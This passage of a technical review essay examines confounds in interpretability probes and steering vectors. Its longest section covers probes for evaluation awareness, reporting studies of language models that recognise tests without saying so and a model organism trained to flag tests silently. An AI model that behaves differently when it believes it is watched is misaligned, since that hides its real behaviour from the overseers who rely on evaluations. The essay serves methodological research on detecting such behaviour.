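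The violated condition is *overlap*, or positivity. *Toward New Directions in Human Biology* defines it as a non-zero probability of every exposure level at every combination of the confounders. Here a LogiQA problem has probability 1 of being deductive and probability 0 of being inductive or abductive. Snoek and colleagues had an easier case when they predicted gender from brain scans while controlling for brain size. Men's brains are larger on average, but researchers can still compare men and women with brains of similar size. They cannot compare deductive and abductive problems within LogiQA if every LogiQA problem counts as deductive.

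The study therefore gives good reason not to infer separate representations of types of reasoning from 100% probe accuracy, but no reason to believe that such representations are absent. It comes close to acknowledging this when it notes that regressing out the benchmark may remove genuine signal and suggests regressing out only option count and response length.

That weaker control would have the opposite problem, because it would leave in other differences between the benchmarks. In the numerical example, the mean for four-option problems is 7.5, so subtracting the mean for each option count leaves residuals around 2.5 for deduction, −2.5 for induction and 0 for abduction. The classes remain perfectly separable, but differences in vocabulary, topic or difficulty could produce that separation. A probe restricted to the two benchmarks with four options was in fact nearly perfect, which shows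 only that option count is not the whole explanation.

Response length is a questionable control. The model writes its response after computing the activations at the end of the prompt, so adjusting for length could remove part of a real difference in how it represents types of reasoning.

The reported score of 33.3% for a probe that received only the number of options also looks wrong. Sahoo and colleagues take it as evidence that the count is an exploitable feature, but the probe should have scored about 66.7%. Two options always mean abduction, which gives 250 correct answers, and guessing either of the other types for all 500 four-option problems gives another 250. A probe that ignored its input would score 33.3%. The mistake does not affect the residuals, because the benchmark already determines the option count.

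### Reasoning traces and steering

Sahoo and colleagues also checked whether the model's written reasoning matched the intended type. They wrote a description of each type of reasoning, embedded the descriptions and the reasoning traces using the model's last-layer activations, and assigned each trace to the most similar description. The assigned type matched the intended one in 42.5% of cases, which they interpret as evidence that the model uses a largely uniform strategy.

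By the paper's criterion, agreement significantly above 33.3% would indicate that the model adapts its strategy. If all 750 traces were classified, the standard error under chance is about 1.7 percentage points, so 42.5% is more than five standard errors above chance. But this agreement could come from benchmark wording that carries over into the traces, rather than from distinct strategies. The modest agreement isn't evidence that the model uses a single strategy either, because nobody checked how often the method recognises a plainly deductive or abductive trace.

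For the steering experiment, the researchers took the difference between the mean activations for two types of reasoning and added it at layer 32 while the model retried problems it had answered wrongly. This corrected 40.0% of them. Random vectors of the same length corrected 31.7% on average. This *random-direction control* is needed because any sufficiently large disturbance can change a wrong answer.

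The experiment used at most 15 problems, and the percentages fit 15 exactly, with the steering vector correcting 6 and the random vectors correcting 4.75 on average. Five of the 20 random vectors did at least as well as the steering vector, so p = (5 + 1)/(20 + 1) = 0.286. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) proves this formula for permutation tests, where adding 1 to the numerator and denominator counts the observed result as one of the draws. With 20 draws, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048. If one random vector does as well as the steering vector, the p-value rises to 2/21, or 0.095.

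A null result from such a test is weak evidence. Suppose each random vector corrects each problem independently with probability 0.317, and the steering vector truly corrects half of the problems. The steering vector would then beat all 20 random vectors in only about 29% of experiments. If it corrected 60% of the problems, nearly twice the random rate, it would beat them all in about 56% of experiments.

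The outcome was also a poor match for the question, because a vector could change the type of reasoning without correcting wrong answers. Sahoo and colleagues report that changes of type were "comparable" for steering and random vectors but give no figures. In a further test, adding two steering vectors at once made the output incoherent every time. Adding two random vectors had the same effect, so the test could not have revealed a difference between directions at that strength.

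Larger experiments show that steering vectors can pass a random-direction control. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, tested vectors for seven behaviours, including refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), on four models, with 68 to 300 held-out questions per behaviour. The steering vectors clearly outperformed random vectors of equal length.

However, passing the control supports a fairly narrow claim. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) used 320 random directions on Qwen3-14B, after calculating that 100 would be too few to reach significance at the 1% level with three comparisons. Its vector against sycophancy had a larger effect than any of the 320. But almost every random direction in a 5,120-dimensional space is nearly perpendicular to the steering vector, so the comparison rules out few other explanations.

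Luo and colleagues also built directions from the same pairs of examples with randomly flipped signs. Of these 320 directions, 4 had a larger effect than the original vector, which was enough for the vector to fail the test. All four pointed largely the same way as the original vector, with cosines above 0.80, so the failure does not show that the vector was unspecific. They therefore warn against treating a failed test as evidence of absence. They also ran a positive control, a vector for switching from English to French, to confirm that their full test could be passed. The reasoning study did not include a positive control.

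### What other probe controls could contribute

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, addressed a separate worry that a probe might learn a task by itself instead of reading the answer from the activations. Their *control task* gives every word a random but fixed label, which a probe can learn only by memorising words. On activations from ELMo, an early language model, a linear probe identified parts of speech with 97.2% accuracy and learned the control task with 71.2%. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its high accuracy on parts of speech is much weaker evidence about the activations. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between a probe's two scores *selectivity*.

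*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the idea to a known confounder, the activation's position. Its probes predict whether an activation from a model's chain of thought will recover the answer when patched into another run, and activations from early positions succeed more often. One control shuffles the success labels among activations at the same position. All 50 probes at the main layers scored higher than this control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC in one model and 0.263 in the other, so they had learned more than position. The same kind of control would not work for the reasoning data, because all problems from one benchmark have the same label. Shuffling within benchmarks therefore changes nothing, and selectivity is zero whatever the model represents.

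*Conditional probing* asks how much the activations add to a baseline that the researcher already has. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, train one probe on the baseline B together with the activations φ(X), and another on B with zeros in place of the activations. The result is

Perf([B; φ(X)]) − Perf([B; 0]),

where Perf is a probe's performance. With word embeddings as the baseline, information about parts of speech persisted into deeper layers of ELMo and RoBERTa than ordinary comparisons had suggested. Some words can be more than one part of speech, which leaves something for the activations to add. But if B is the benchmark, the second probe already predicts the type of reasoning perfectly and the difference is again zero.

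In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) reverse the direction of prediction with an *encoding probe*, which predicts activations from several properties at once. They then leave out one property at a time and measure how much more variance goes unexplained. In BERT, removing syntactic features increased the unexplained variance even when the probe still had features of the words themselves, so word identity did not account for all of the syntactic information. In the reasoning data, reasoning type and benchmark would be duplicate predictors, so removing either would make almost no difference, while removing both would make a large one. This pattern would at least show that the data cannot separate the effect of reasoning type from that of benchmark.

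### A data set that could answer the question

The remedy is again a crossed design, with every type of reasoning written in every format, as researchers have done for probes of evaluation awareness. A set of three statements can supply all three types with nearly the same vocabulary:

- Rule: every parcel from the north depot has a blue label.
- Case: these parcels came from the north depot.
- Result: these parcels have blue labels.

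In a deductive problem, the model is given the rule and the case and has to infer the result. In an inductive problem, it is given the case and the result and has to infer the rule. In an abductive problem, it is given the rule and the result and has to infer the case that best explains the result. Each problem could appear in the layout of each of the three benchmarks, once with two answer options and once with four. Forty scenarios, each used for all three types of reasoning, would give 40 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 720 problems, about as many as in the original study.

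Every layout and option count would now contain equal numbers of each type, so regressing out format would leave the differences between the types' means intact. A fall in the probe's accuracy to chance would be informative. A stricter test would train the probe on two layouts and test it on the third, using new scenarios so the probe could not rely on familiar content.

The design cannot remove every difference in wording, because asking for a rule is part of what makes a problem inductive. A probe that transferred across formats might therefore detect the type of question even if the model solved every type in the same way. Researchers could test this by ablating the probe's direction and checking whether performance falls on only one type of problem, in every format.

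## Evaluation-awareness probes, prompt format and model size

*Evaluation awareness* is a language model's recognition that someone is testing it rather than using it. Safety evaluations assume that behaviour in a test predicts behaviour in deployment, which may be false if a model can recognise a test and behaves better in one. Developers usually look for evaluation awareness by having another model search the written reasoning for remarks such as "this appears to be a test", but a model can recognise a test without saying so. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites results from the UK AI Security Institute on two releases of Anthropic's Claude. When the institute asked afterwards, Opus 4.6 identified evaluations 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. Yet Opus 4.6 mentioned being evaluated without being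 asked in only 2.3% of cases, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5.

Probes might detect this silent recognition in the activations. In the standard method, researchers record activations on prompts that suggest an evaluation and on prompts that suggest deployment, and take the difference between the two means as the direction for evaluation awareness. They then measure how well this direction separates new prompts. Jord Nguyen and colleagues applied this method to Llama-3.3-70B in 2025. The usual test set is a part of the Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD) with 200 items labelled as testing and 200 as deployment.

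*Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Su and colleagues, 2025) used this method on models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters and reported that evaluation awareness grows with model size according to a power law. It proposed using the law to forecast deceptive behaviour in larger models. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) found no such law in 11 models. In the Gemma 2 family, the probe's AUROC fell from 0.756 at 2 billion parameters to 0.586 at 27 billion, and in Qwen2.5 it went up and down. Both studies assume that the score measures awareness rather than some other difference between the two kinds of prompt.

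### Crossing context with format

Evaluation prompts tend to look like benchmark questions, with fixed templates and lettered options, while deployment prompts tend to look like chat. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) used a crossed design to separate context from format and tested two probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The table gives the percentage of prompts that each probe labelled as evaluation at layer 24.

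| Context and format | Source of the text | Standard probe | Probe trained on all four cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation, benchmark | MMLU, ARC and GSM8K questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Evaluation, casual | First turns of MuTual dialogues | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Deployment, casual | First user messages from ShareGPT | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Deployment, benchmark | ShareGPT messages rewritten as benchmark questions | 94.5% | 7.2% |

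Devbunova trained the standard probe only on length-matched benchmark questions and casual ShareGPT messages. Each context always appears in the same format in these data, and the gap between the two contexts is 98.8 percentage points. With format held fixed, the gap shrinks to 4.3 points for benchmark prompts and to zero for casual ones. The association nearly disappears but does not reverse, although the probe looks inverted when tested only on the two combinations of context and format it was not trained on.

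The fixed template seems to matter more than formal language. When Devbunova had another model rewrite the ShareGPT messages in an academic tone but left them free-form, the standard probe labelled almost none of them as evaluation. An early version of the benchmark rewrites accidentally included answers, and the probe labelled only 55–70% of those rewrites as evaluation. Removing the answers raised the figure to 94–95%, so the answers had been masking part of the effect of format.

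The second probe, trained on all four cells, handled the new combinations well. Devbunova concludes that a probe can learn context once format no longer predicts the label. However, all of the deployment text and none of the evaluation text comes from ShareGPT, so a probe that detected the topics and requests typical of ShareGPT users would produce the same results. Testing on a held-out 20% of the prompts does not rule this out, because those prompts come from the same sources as the training data.

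The casual evaluation prompts make this explanation more plausible. They are the first turns of dialogues from MuTual, a test of reasoning about dialogues, and they omit the test question. They contain little evidence that the model is being evaluated, so the standard probe may well have been right to classify 0% of them as evaluation, and the second probe's 100% is easier to explain by source than by context. Neither probe classified any of 920 harmful requests from the safety benchmarks AdvBench and HarmBench as evaluation. The probes may have missed the model's awareness, or the model may have had none, since the dataset labels record where a prompt came from and not what the model recognised. A better test would use several sources for each cell and keep some of them entirely out of training.

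*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) applied directions built from a separate set of prompts to Devbunova's data. In ten Gemma models, the AUROC was between 0.63 and 0.75 at the best layer and between 0.46 and 0.60 when averaged over layers. The best-layer scores suggest that the directions carry some information beyond format, but the ShareGPT confound is still present, and choosing the best layer on the test data inflates those scores.

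Asking the models directly did not avoid the problem. Across 32 runs on the same data, the best AUROC was 0.622, and some models that had done well on ordinary transcripts fell to chance because they classified by format. Nayan and colleagues argue that the internal representation is more robust, because a probe trained on SAD prompts kept an AUROC of at least 0.98 after they rewrote the prompts. But the rewrites added the same instructions to testing and deployment prompts, so the original differences between them remained.

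Reliance on format may also vary with model size. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, asked models to explain why a prompt looked like an evaluation. Formatting and artificial-looking inputs made up over 90% of the reasons given by models below 5 billion parameters, but about 60% of those given by models near 12 billion. These explanations may not match what the models compute. If they do match, equal probe scores in a small and a large model could have different causes.

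### The same tasks in 36 pairs of framings

Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, removed differences in source and format from the prompts used to build the direction. Noël wrote six short paragraphs that present a task as part of an evaluation and six that present it as deployment, then placed each around the same task text. One evaluation framing describes a trial that human supervisors are watching, and one deployment framing describes a private chat that nobody records or grades. Pairing each evaluation framing with each deployment framing gives 36 pairs, and each pair gives a direction at every layer of a model.

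Noël tested each direction on the 400 SAD items and summarised a model's results by the *folded AUROC*, the statistic that Chaudhary and colleagues also plot:

score = max over layers of |AUROC − 0.5|.

The absolute value discards the sign, so a direction with an AUROC of 0.3 gets the same score as one with 0.7, even though the first tends to rank deployment items as more evaluation-like than testing items. Taking the maximum then selects the layer that best separates the two kinds of items, whether or not it ranks them in the right order.

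The next table shows the scores of four Qwen2.5 models when the deployment framing changes and the evaluation framing is always the monitored trial. The last column is the correlation between the score and the logarithm of the parameter count.

| Deployment framing | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent partway through a user's job | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
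| Model serving requests from an app | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| Private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

The framing is an effect modifier for the relationship between model size and score. Over all 36 pairs, the correlation between size and score ranged from −0.99 to +0.94, with 21 positive and 15 negative. A researcher who used only the first framing would conclude that awareness increases with size, while using only the third would lead to the opposite conclusion.

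With only four models, a correlation must exceed 0.95 in absolute value to differ significantly from zero at the 5% level, and only two of the 36 do. The −0.82 in the table is due entirely to the smallest model, because the other three models' scores are within 0.002 of one another. Even if a coin toss decided the sign of each correlation, there would be an 83% chance of finding both signs in all six evaluation framings, as Noël did.

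To check whether the slopes were noise, Noël split the test items into halves and calculated each slope separately in each half. The two sets of slopes correlated at 0.87 after a correction for the smaller samples, so a pair of framings gives much the same trend on new items. These models therefore respond to each framing in a stable way, but because both halves used the same four models, the check can't establish whether other models of the same sizes would follow the same trend.

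The ranges were similar in two other families, with correlations from −0.62 to +1.00 across six sizes of Qwen3 and from −0.84 to +1.00 across four sizes of OLMo-2. The correlation was positive for 67% of the Qwen3 pairs and 83% of the OLMo-2 pairs. An increase with size was therefore more common in all three families, but a study that used a single pair would still often find the opposite.

The directions also depended on the framing. Directions built from the same pair but different tasks had an average cosine similarity of 0.9995, compared with 0.37 for directions from different pairs. If all the framings isolated one concept of being evaluated, their directions should have been much more alike.

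### How much of the score belongs to the model

Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out *generalizability theory* in 1972 for measurements whose results depend on the procedure. It treats each choice in the procedure as a *facet* and divides the variance of the scores among the facets and their interactions. Suppose several examiners mark the same students' essays. A harsh examiner lowers every mark without changing the ranking, but an examiner who prefers one student's style changes the ranking. The second effect is an interaction between examiner and student. In Noël's analysis, the models correspond to the students, the framings to the examiners, and the test items to the essay questions.

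Differences between the four Qwen2.5 models accounted for 0.8% of the variance in the scores. The reliability of a ranking of models is

Eρ²(k, n) = σ²_m / (σ²_m + σ²_mw/k + σ²_mi/n + σ²_res/(kn)),

where k is the number of framing pairs and n the number of blocks of test items. The variance between models is σ²_m, while σ²_mw and σ²_mi are the variances of the interactions of model with framing and of model with items. The remaining variance that affects the ranking is σ²_res. A value of 1 means that the same ranking would come out with new framings and items, and a value near 0 means that the ranking says almost nothing about the models. A framing that raises every model's score equally does not appear in the formula.

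Noël's results imply that if σ²_m is 1, then σ²_mw is about 46, σ²_mi about 3.4 and σ²_res about 6. With one framing pair and one block of items, the reliability is

1 / (1 + 46 + 3.4 + 6) = 0.018.

An unlimited supply of items removes the last two terms but leaves the 46, so the reliability rises only to 1/47, or 0.021. A framing that favours the 3B model also favours it on new items, so testing more items only gives a more precise estimate of that advantage. Using more framings averages it out, and with unlimited framings and the study's four blocks of items, the reliability rises to 1/(1 + 3.4/4), or 0.54.

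The published scores of these four models span 0.102, but their scores averaged over all of Noël's framings span only 0.023. If the models differed as much as their published scores suggest, about nine framing pairs would be enough to reach the conventional reliability standard of 0.80. The 36 pairs also provide less information than 36 independent pairs would, because they reuse the same six framings on each side. Treating the pairs as independent gives the full design a reliability of 0.63, but accounting for the shared framings lowers it to 0.26.

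The 0.8% is very imprecise because an estimate of the variance between four models has only three degrees of freedom. It might also be higher for models that differ from each other more than the four sizes of Qwen2.5 do. Differences between models accounted for 3.2% of the variance in Qwen3 and 13.1% in OLMo-2, where a single-framing design had a reliability of 0.26. In all three families, however, the interaction between model and framing accounted for more variance than differences between models did.

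Details that papers rarely report also mattered. Noël wrote 12 versions of the scoring code, all consistent with the published description. They differed in choices such as which layers to include, whether to drop tokens that contain only spaces, and how the prompt file marks line breaks. The choice of version accounted for 27.5% of the variance, more than any other component. At one point in the project, changing only the line-break characters reversed the sign of a main result.

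### Scores without a concept of evaluation

The test set can be confounded even when researchers vary the framing used to build a direction. The testing items in SAD are synthetic multiple-choice questions, while the deployment items are real user requests. Noël trained a classifier only on word frequencies, and it separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.993. Words such as "choices" indicated testing, and others such as "write" indicated deployment. The AUROC was 0.515 with shuffled labels and 0.595 with length as the only feature.

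This does not prove that the probes rely on those words, because the classifier learned from SAD's labels and the probe directions did not. But it means a direction related to wording or format could score well without representing evaluation. *PRISM* (2026) found the same weakness in a probe by Sahar Abdelnabi and Ahmed Salem, which detected sentences showing test awareness in a model's reasoning with 95.1% accuracy. A word-count classifier reached 96.5% on the same kind of sentences, mostly by using words such as "test" and "hypothetical".

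Noël also measured how well a direction with no meaning would score. The contrastive set that Manek used contains about 200 questions, each with two alternative answers. If a_i and b_i are the activations for the two answers to question i, the published direction is the average of a_i − b_i. As a version of Hewitt and Liang's control task, Noël gave each difference a random sign:

d(s) = (1/n) Σ s_i (a_i − b_i), with each s_i equal to +1 or −1.

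This keeps the prompts and the procedure but removes the distinction between evaluation and deployment. Across four Qwen2.5 models, each with two prompt formats, the random directions' average scores were 70% to 116% of the published scores. For the 7B model, they scored 0.220 and 0.203, both higher than the published 0.190.

The random directions score well partly because the statistic counts inversions as successes and takes the best of dozens of layers. The two groups of items also differ in so many ways that almost any direction separates them a little. Zero is therefore the wrong baseline for a score of 0.19. Manek's published code contains both prompt layouts but does not record which one produced the results. One model exceeded the random directions by at least two standard deviations with the first layout, and two other models did with the second, but no model did with both.

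### What survives of the two scaling studies

For Chaudhary and colleagues' models, Noël could correct only for the advantage of picking the best layer. That advantage accounts for about 30% of the typical score but barely grows with model size, so subtracting it lowers the score's correlation with size only from +0.600 to +0.561. Nobody has yet tested this correlation with other framings or compared it with results from random directions, which would require rerunning models of up to 70 billion parameters.

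Model size is also confounded with model family, since the smallest model is a Gemma and the largest a Llama. Chaudhary and colleagues left the Qwen family out of their main analysis, partly because of reports that Qwen models had seen benchmark data in training and partly because Qwen's scores were anomalous and did not rise with size. Excluding a family because it lacks the expected trend makes the trend look more general than it is. The paper counts 15 models but names only ten outside the Qwen family.

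Manek looked for signs that the models had memorised the SAD items and found none. The models could not complete the items accurately from their beginnings, and they predicted the text less well than that of other SAD items. Noël objects that the second test compares multiple-choice questions with free-form text. But Noël's own results also weaken the case for contamination. Contamination is a property of the model, so it should raise the model's score whatever the framing, yet the smaller Qwen2.5 models outscored the larger ones with exactly half of the 36 framing pairs.

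Noël attributes the disagreement about the sign to the choice of prompts. Both published correlations fall within the range that the 36 pairs produced, so framing can produce either sign. However, the prompts probably do not explain why these two studies disagree, since both describe using the same 203 contrastive prompts from Nguyen and colleagues and the same SAD items. A simpler explanation is that they tested different models, and details of the implementation may also have differed. Chaudhary and colleagues themselves found that changing the chat template, the standard text that marks the turns of a conversation, substantially altered the score of one 20-billion-parameter model.

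Manek's main claim was that the layer with the strongest signal moves from late to early as models grow. In Qwen2.5, the peak was 96–97% of the way through the 1.5B and 3B models, but only 2–3% of the way through the 14B and 32B models. When Noël resampled the test items, the peak typically moved across 26% of the layers, and in one model across 83%. The AUROC is nearly the same at many layers, so small changes in the items affect which layer scores highest, and the data do not identify the peak's depth. A shift from 97% to 2% is much larger than the typical movement, so the depth may really change with size, but establishing that would require the whole distribution of peak locations for each model.

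A very early peak would also be weak evidence of awareness. Manek numbers the layers from 1 and records activations as they enter each layer, so a depth of 0.021 in the 48-layer Qwen2.5-14B would be the input to the first layer. There, each activation is the fixed vector for a single token and contains nothing about the rest of the prompt. Averaging a projection of these vectors over all tokens gives a weighted word count, which can separate multiple-choice questions from ordinary requests but cannot show that the model understands its situation. A peak at this depth would therefore not support Manek's suggestion that larger models might represent the evaluation context more abstractly and make it available in earlier layers.

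### Matched prompts and better labels

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, built directions from 16 matched pairs of prompts that place the model in conversation with either a real user or an AI evaluator. They tested six models with 7 to 49 billion parameters on ordinary chats and on questions from an honesty benchmark. Every model had a layer with an AUROC above 0.7, and a control with random directions indicated that this was not a general property of the activations. The AUROC was below 0.5 at several layers, particularly in the Olmo models. These inversions are visible because they kept the sign; a folded score would have counted them as awareness. Only the prompts used to define the directions were matched, so context still varied together with source and format in the test set.

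The probe's score for a prompt hardly predicted whether the model would mention being tested. The absolute rank correlation was below 0.19 at every layer, and for four of the six models its peak was no higher than the peak for random directions. These low correlations are limited evidence against the probe, because at least 93.9% of each model's responses contained no sign of evaluation awareness, leaving little variation to predict. However, adding the probe's direction to the activations, with the sign that corresponds to evaluation, made three of the four models tested talk about evaluation more.

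A change in safety behaviour would be harder to interpret, because the direction might also affect refusal independently of evaluation awareness. Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (*Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, 2026) tested this in QwQ-32B by fixing the activations of neurons associated with remarks about being tested. The model refused fewer harmful requests, even in responses that would not have contained such remarks. When they preserved the part of the neurons' output along a known refusal direction, about half of the lost refusals returned.

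To get reliable labels, Donnelly and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B to add a section sign to its answer whenever it recognised an evaluation, without mentioning the evaluation in its reasoning. The sign labels each prompt independently of its source. It appeared in 99.7% of answers to MMLU questions but only 5.0% of answers to HarmBench requests. When the system prompt stated that the interaction was an evaluation, the HarmBench figure rose to 94.3%. This model seems to recognise tests mainly when they look like exam questions, which suggests that probes labelling HarmBench as deployment may correctly reflect what a model has recognised.

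None of the ten probes that Donnelly and colleagues tested consistently beat chance at predicting the sign. They had built the probes on the original model, before it learned to use the sign, so the additional training may explain some of the poor performance. Even so, a direction that separates evaluation prompts from deployment prompts may not predict which individual prompts a model treats as a test.

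Better test sets can remove some of the confounding that matched framings leave. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) took real deployment tasks from records of staff working with Claude Code. If the evaluation and deployment tasks are alike, any remaining difference must come from the environment, such as simulated files or tools. The case study notes that suspicion caused by the task itself matters less for validity, since the same task would also raise it in deployment.

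The model that wrote the transcripts is another confounder. In Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues' *EvalDetectBench* (2026), six models wrote deployment transcripts, and each model judged whether transcripts from all six came from an evaluation. Which model wrote the transcript explained 11.25% of the variance in the judgements. All six judges rated transcripts by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most deployment-like. Li and colleagues found that mixing transcripts from different writers could change which models appeared most evaluation-aware. They recommend using deployment transcripts from the same model family as the model under test.

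## Regression probes that rely on directions the network does not use

Better prompts can stop a probe from learning format or source instead of a concept. But even with perfect prompts, a regression gives weight to any activations that improve its predictions, including ones the network ignores and ones that contain no information about the concept on their own.

### Suppressor variables

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) described the problem for brain recordings in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. Suppose one electrode picks up a brain signal plus a distractor, such as the heartbeat, while another picks up only the distractor. Subtracting the second recording from the first gives the signal exactly, so the best decoder has weights of 1 and −1. Anyone who took the weights as a map of the brain would conclude that both electrodes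 record the signal equally strongly.

The distractor-only electrode is a *suppressor*, a variable that is unrelated to the target but improves predictions by removing noise from another variable. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) gives a medical example in which a disease depends on blood pressure but not on age. Normal blood pressure varies with age, so a good model gives age a nonzero weight to correct for this variation. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) notes that suppressors also distort the results of common methods for crediting input features.

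If the suppressor also contains a little of the signal, the sign of its weight can mislead too. Let

x₁ = s + d and x₂ = d + 0.3s,

where s and d are uncorrelated and each has variance 1. Since x₁ − x₂ = 0.7s, the exact decoder is

s = (x₁ − x₂)/0.7 = 1.43x₁ − 1.43x₂.

Regressing s on x₂ alone gives a slope of +0.28, but adding x₁ to the regression changes the weight on x₂ to −1.43. The sign reverses because x₁ is a collider of s and d. If x₁ stays fixed, a one-unit increase in s requires a one-unit decrease in d, and together these changes lower x₂ by 0.7. Controlling for x₁ is still right here because the aim is only to predict s.

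The sign of a decoder weight also depends on the distractor. If x₂ were −d + 0.3s, the exact decoder would be (x₁ + x₂)/1.3, with both weights positive, even though x₂ would have the same relationship to s as before.

### Turning weights into patterns

Haufe and colleagues proposed a transformation that recovers how strongly each measurement reflects the decoded signal. If a probe has weights w and output ŝ = w · x, its *pattern* is

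a = Σw / var(ŝ),

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the measurements. Each entry of a is the slope of one measurement on the probe's output. In the example, x₁ has variance 2, x₂ has variance 1.09 and their covariance is 1.3, so the entries are

(2 − 1.3)/0.7 = 1 and (1.3 − 1.09)/0.7 = 0.3.

These are the amounts of s in x₁ and x₂.

In simulations with 64 channels and a known pattern, the weights of an unregularised classifier correlated with the true pattern at only 0.44. Regularisation, which penalises large weights, raised the correlation to 0.65 or 0.76 depending on the penalty. The transformed weights had correlations of 0.96 to 0.99. All the classifiers also had large weights in a region that contained no signal, and these weights were stable enough across simulations to pass a significance test.

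For a least-squares probe, the pattern is proportional to the covariance of each activation with the target. When the target is a yes-or-no label, it is proportional to the difference between the two class means. The difference-of-means directions common in research on truth and evaluation awareness are therefore patterns, unlike the weight vectors of regression probes.

The distinction matters for steering. Adding the pattern (1, 0.3) to the activations raises s by 1 and leaves d unchanged. Adding the weight vector (1.43, −1.43) raises s by 4.08 but also lowers d by 2.65. The change in d could affect anything the network computes from d, and could even shift the network's behaviour in the direction opposite to the one intended.

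Neither vector shows how the network reads s. The network might use x₁ alone despite the noise, in which case changing x₂ would have no effect. The transformation also does not remove confounding, since any activation that correlates with s for another reason also appears in the pattern. Regularisation and correlations between sources can still affect the signs of the transformed values, so *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* uses only their magnitudes.

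### Why least squares inflates quiet directions

A suppressor that records the distractor more faintly needs a larger weight. Under the general formula in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), a channel that records the distractor at a hundredth of its strength in the main channel needs a weight 100 times as large as the main channel's. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, show the same effect in networks along directions where activations hardly vary.

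They compare ordinary least squares, which minimises only the squared prediction error, with ridge regression, which adds a penalty of λ times the sum of the squared weights. The comparison is simplest along the principal components of the activations. These are perpendicular directions along which the activations are uncorrelated across the data set, so the regression splits into a separate problem for each one. If z_j is the position of example j along a component and f_j is its target value, both with their means subtracted, the weight w minimises

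Σ (w z_j − f_j)² + λw².

Setting the derivative to zero and dividing by the number of examples n gives

w = cov(z, f) / (var(z) + λ/n).

Without a penalty, the weight is the covariance divided by the variance. A component unrelated to the target has a small covariance with it by chance, typically σ_z σ_f/√n, where σ_z and σ_f are the standard deviations of the component and the target. Its unregularised weight is therefore about σ_f/(σ_z √n), which grows without limit as σ_z approaches zero. The table shows this for three invented components, with a target variance of 1 and with n = 8,000 and λ = 10,000 taken from one of the study's experiments.

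| Component | Standard deviation | Covariance with target | Unregularised weight | Ridge weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Related to the target | 2 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Unrelated, loud | 2 | 0.022 | 0.006 | 0.004 |
| Unrelated, quiet | 0.01 | 0.00011 | 1.12 | 0.00009 |

Least squares gives the small, meaningless component more than four times the weight of the related one. This large weight hardly affects the predictions, because a weight of 1.12 on values around 0.01 changes them by only about 0.01. But it mostly determines the direction of the weight vector, which researchers use for steering.

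In this basis, a component's weight always has the same sign as its covariance with the target, because the denominator is positive. An individual neuron's weight can have the opposite sign to its covariance, because neurons' activations are correlated. In the two-channel example, the loud component (variance 2.92) and the quiet component (variance 0.17) both have positive covariance with s, and their weights are 0.34 and 1.99. The quiet component runs along 0.58x₁ − 0.82x₂, so its large positive weight produces the negative weight on x₂.

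Ridge regression can reverse that sign. With k = λ/n, the weights on x₁ and x₂ are proportional to 0.7 + k and 0.3k − 0.7, so the weight on x₂ becomes positive once k exceeds 2.33. As k grows further, the weights approach the direction (1, 0.3), which is Haufe's pattern. A ridge probe therefore lies between the exact decoder and the pattern. At a moderate penalty the sign can still be misleading, which is consistent with the warning by Haufe and colleagues that regularisation alone does not make weights interpretable.

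### Swapping a direction's value between two inputs

To find out whether a network uses a direction, Emneby and colleagues change the activations along it. One of their experiments uses prompts of the form "{name} was born in 19", which Llama-2-7B completes with the digit for the decade. They run the model on a base prompt about someone born in, say, the 1920s, and on a source prompt about someone born in the 1980s. They then replace the base activation's value along a unit direction v with the source's value:

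new activation = a_base + (v · a_source − v · a_base)v.

If the model reads birth year from v, its prediction should move from the 1920s to the 1980s. A direction is *intervention-faithful* to the extent that intervening on it changes the output as the intended change in the target implies. The *intervention loss* is the mean squared difference between the actual output and the output implied by that intended change.

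*Distributed Alignment Search* (DAS) swaps parts of a network's activations between inputs, both to find a direction and to test it. The method, from *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023), starts with a hypothesis about which variables the network computes. DAS rotates the activations, swaps selected coordinates between inputs and rotates them back. Gradient descent adjusts the rotation until the outputs match those expected under the hypothesis. The rotation is therefore trained to control the network's output, whereas a probe is trained to decode the variable.

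A toy network in the paper shows why the rotation matters. It outputs "true" only when both inputs are true, but its two hidden neurons contain the inputs rotated by 20 degrees. Suppose the base inputs are false and true and the source inputs are both true. Swapping in the first neuron's source value should change the output to "true", but the change is too small because part of the first input is stored in the other neuron. After rotating the activations back by 20 degrees, every such swap produces the expected output.

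### Results on two testbeds

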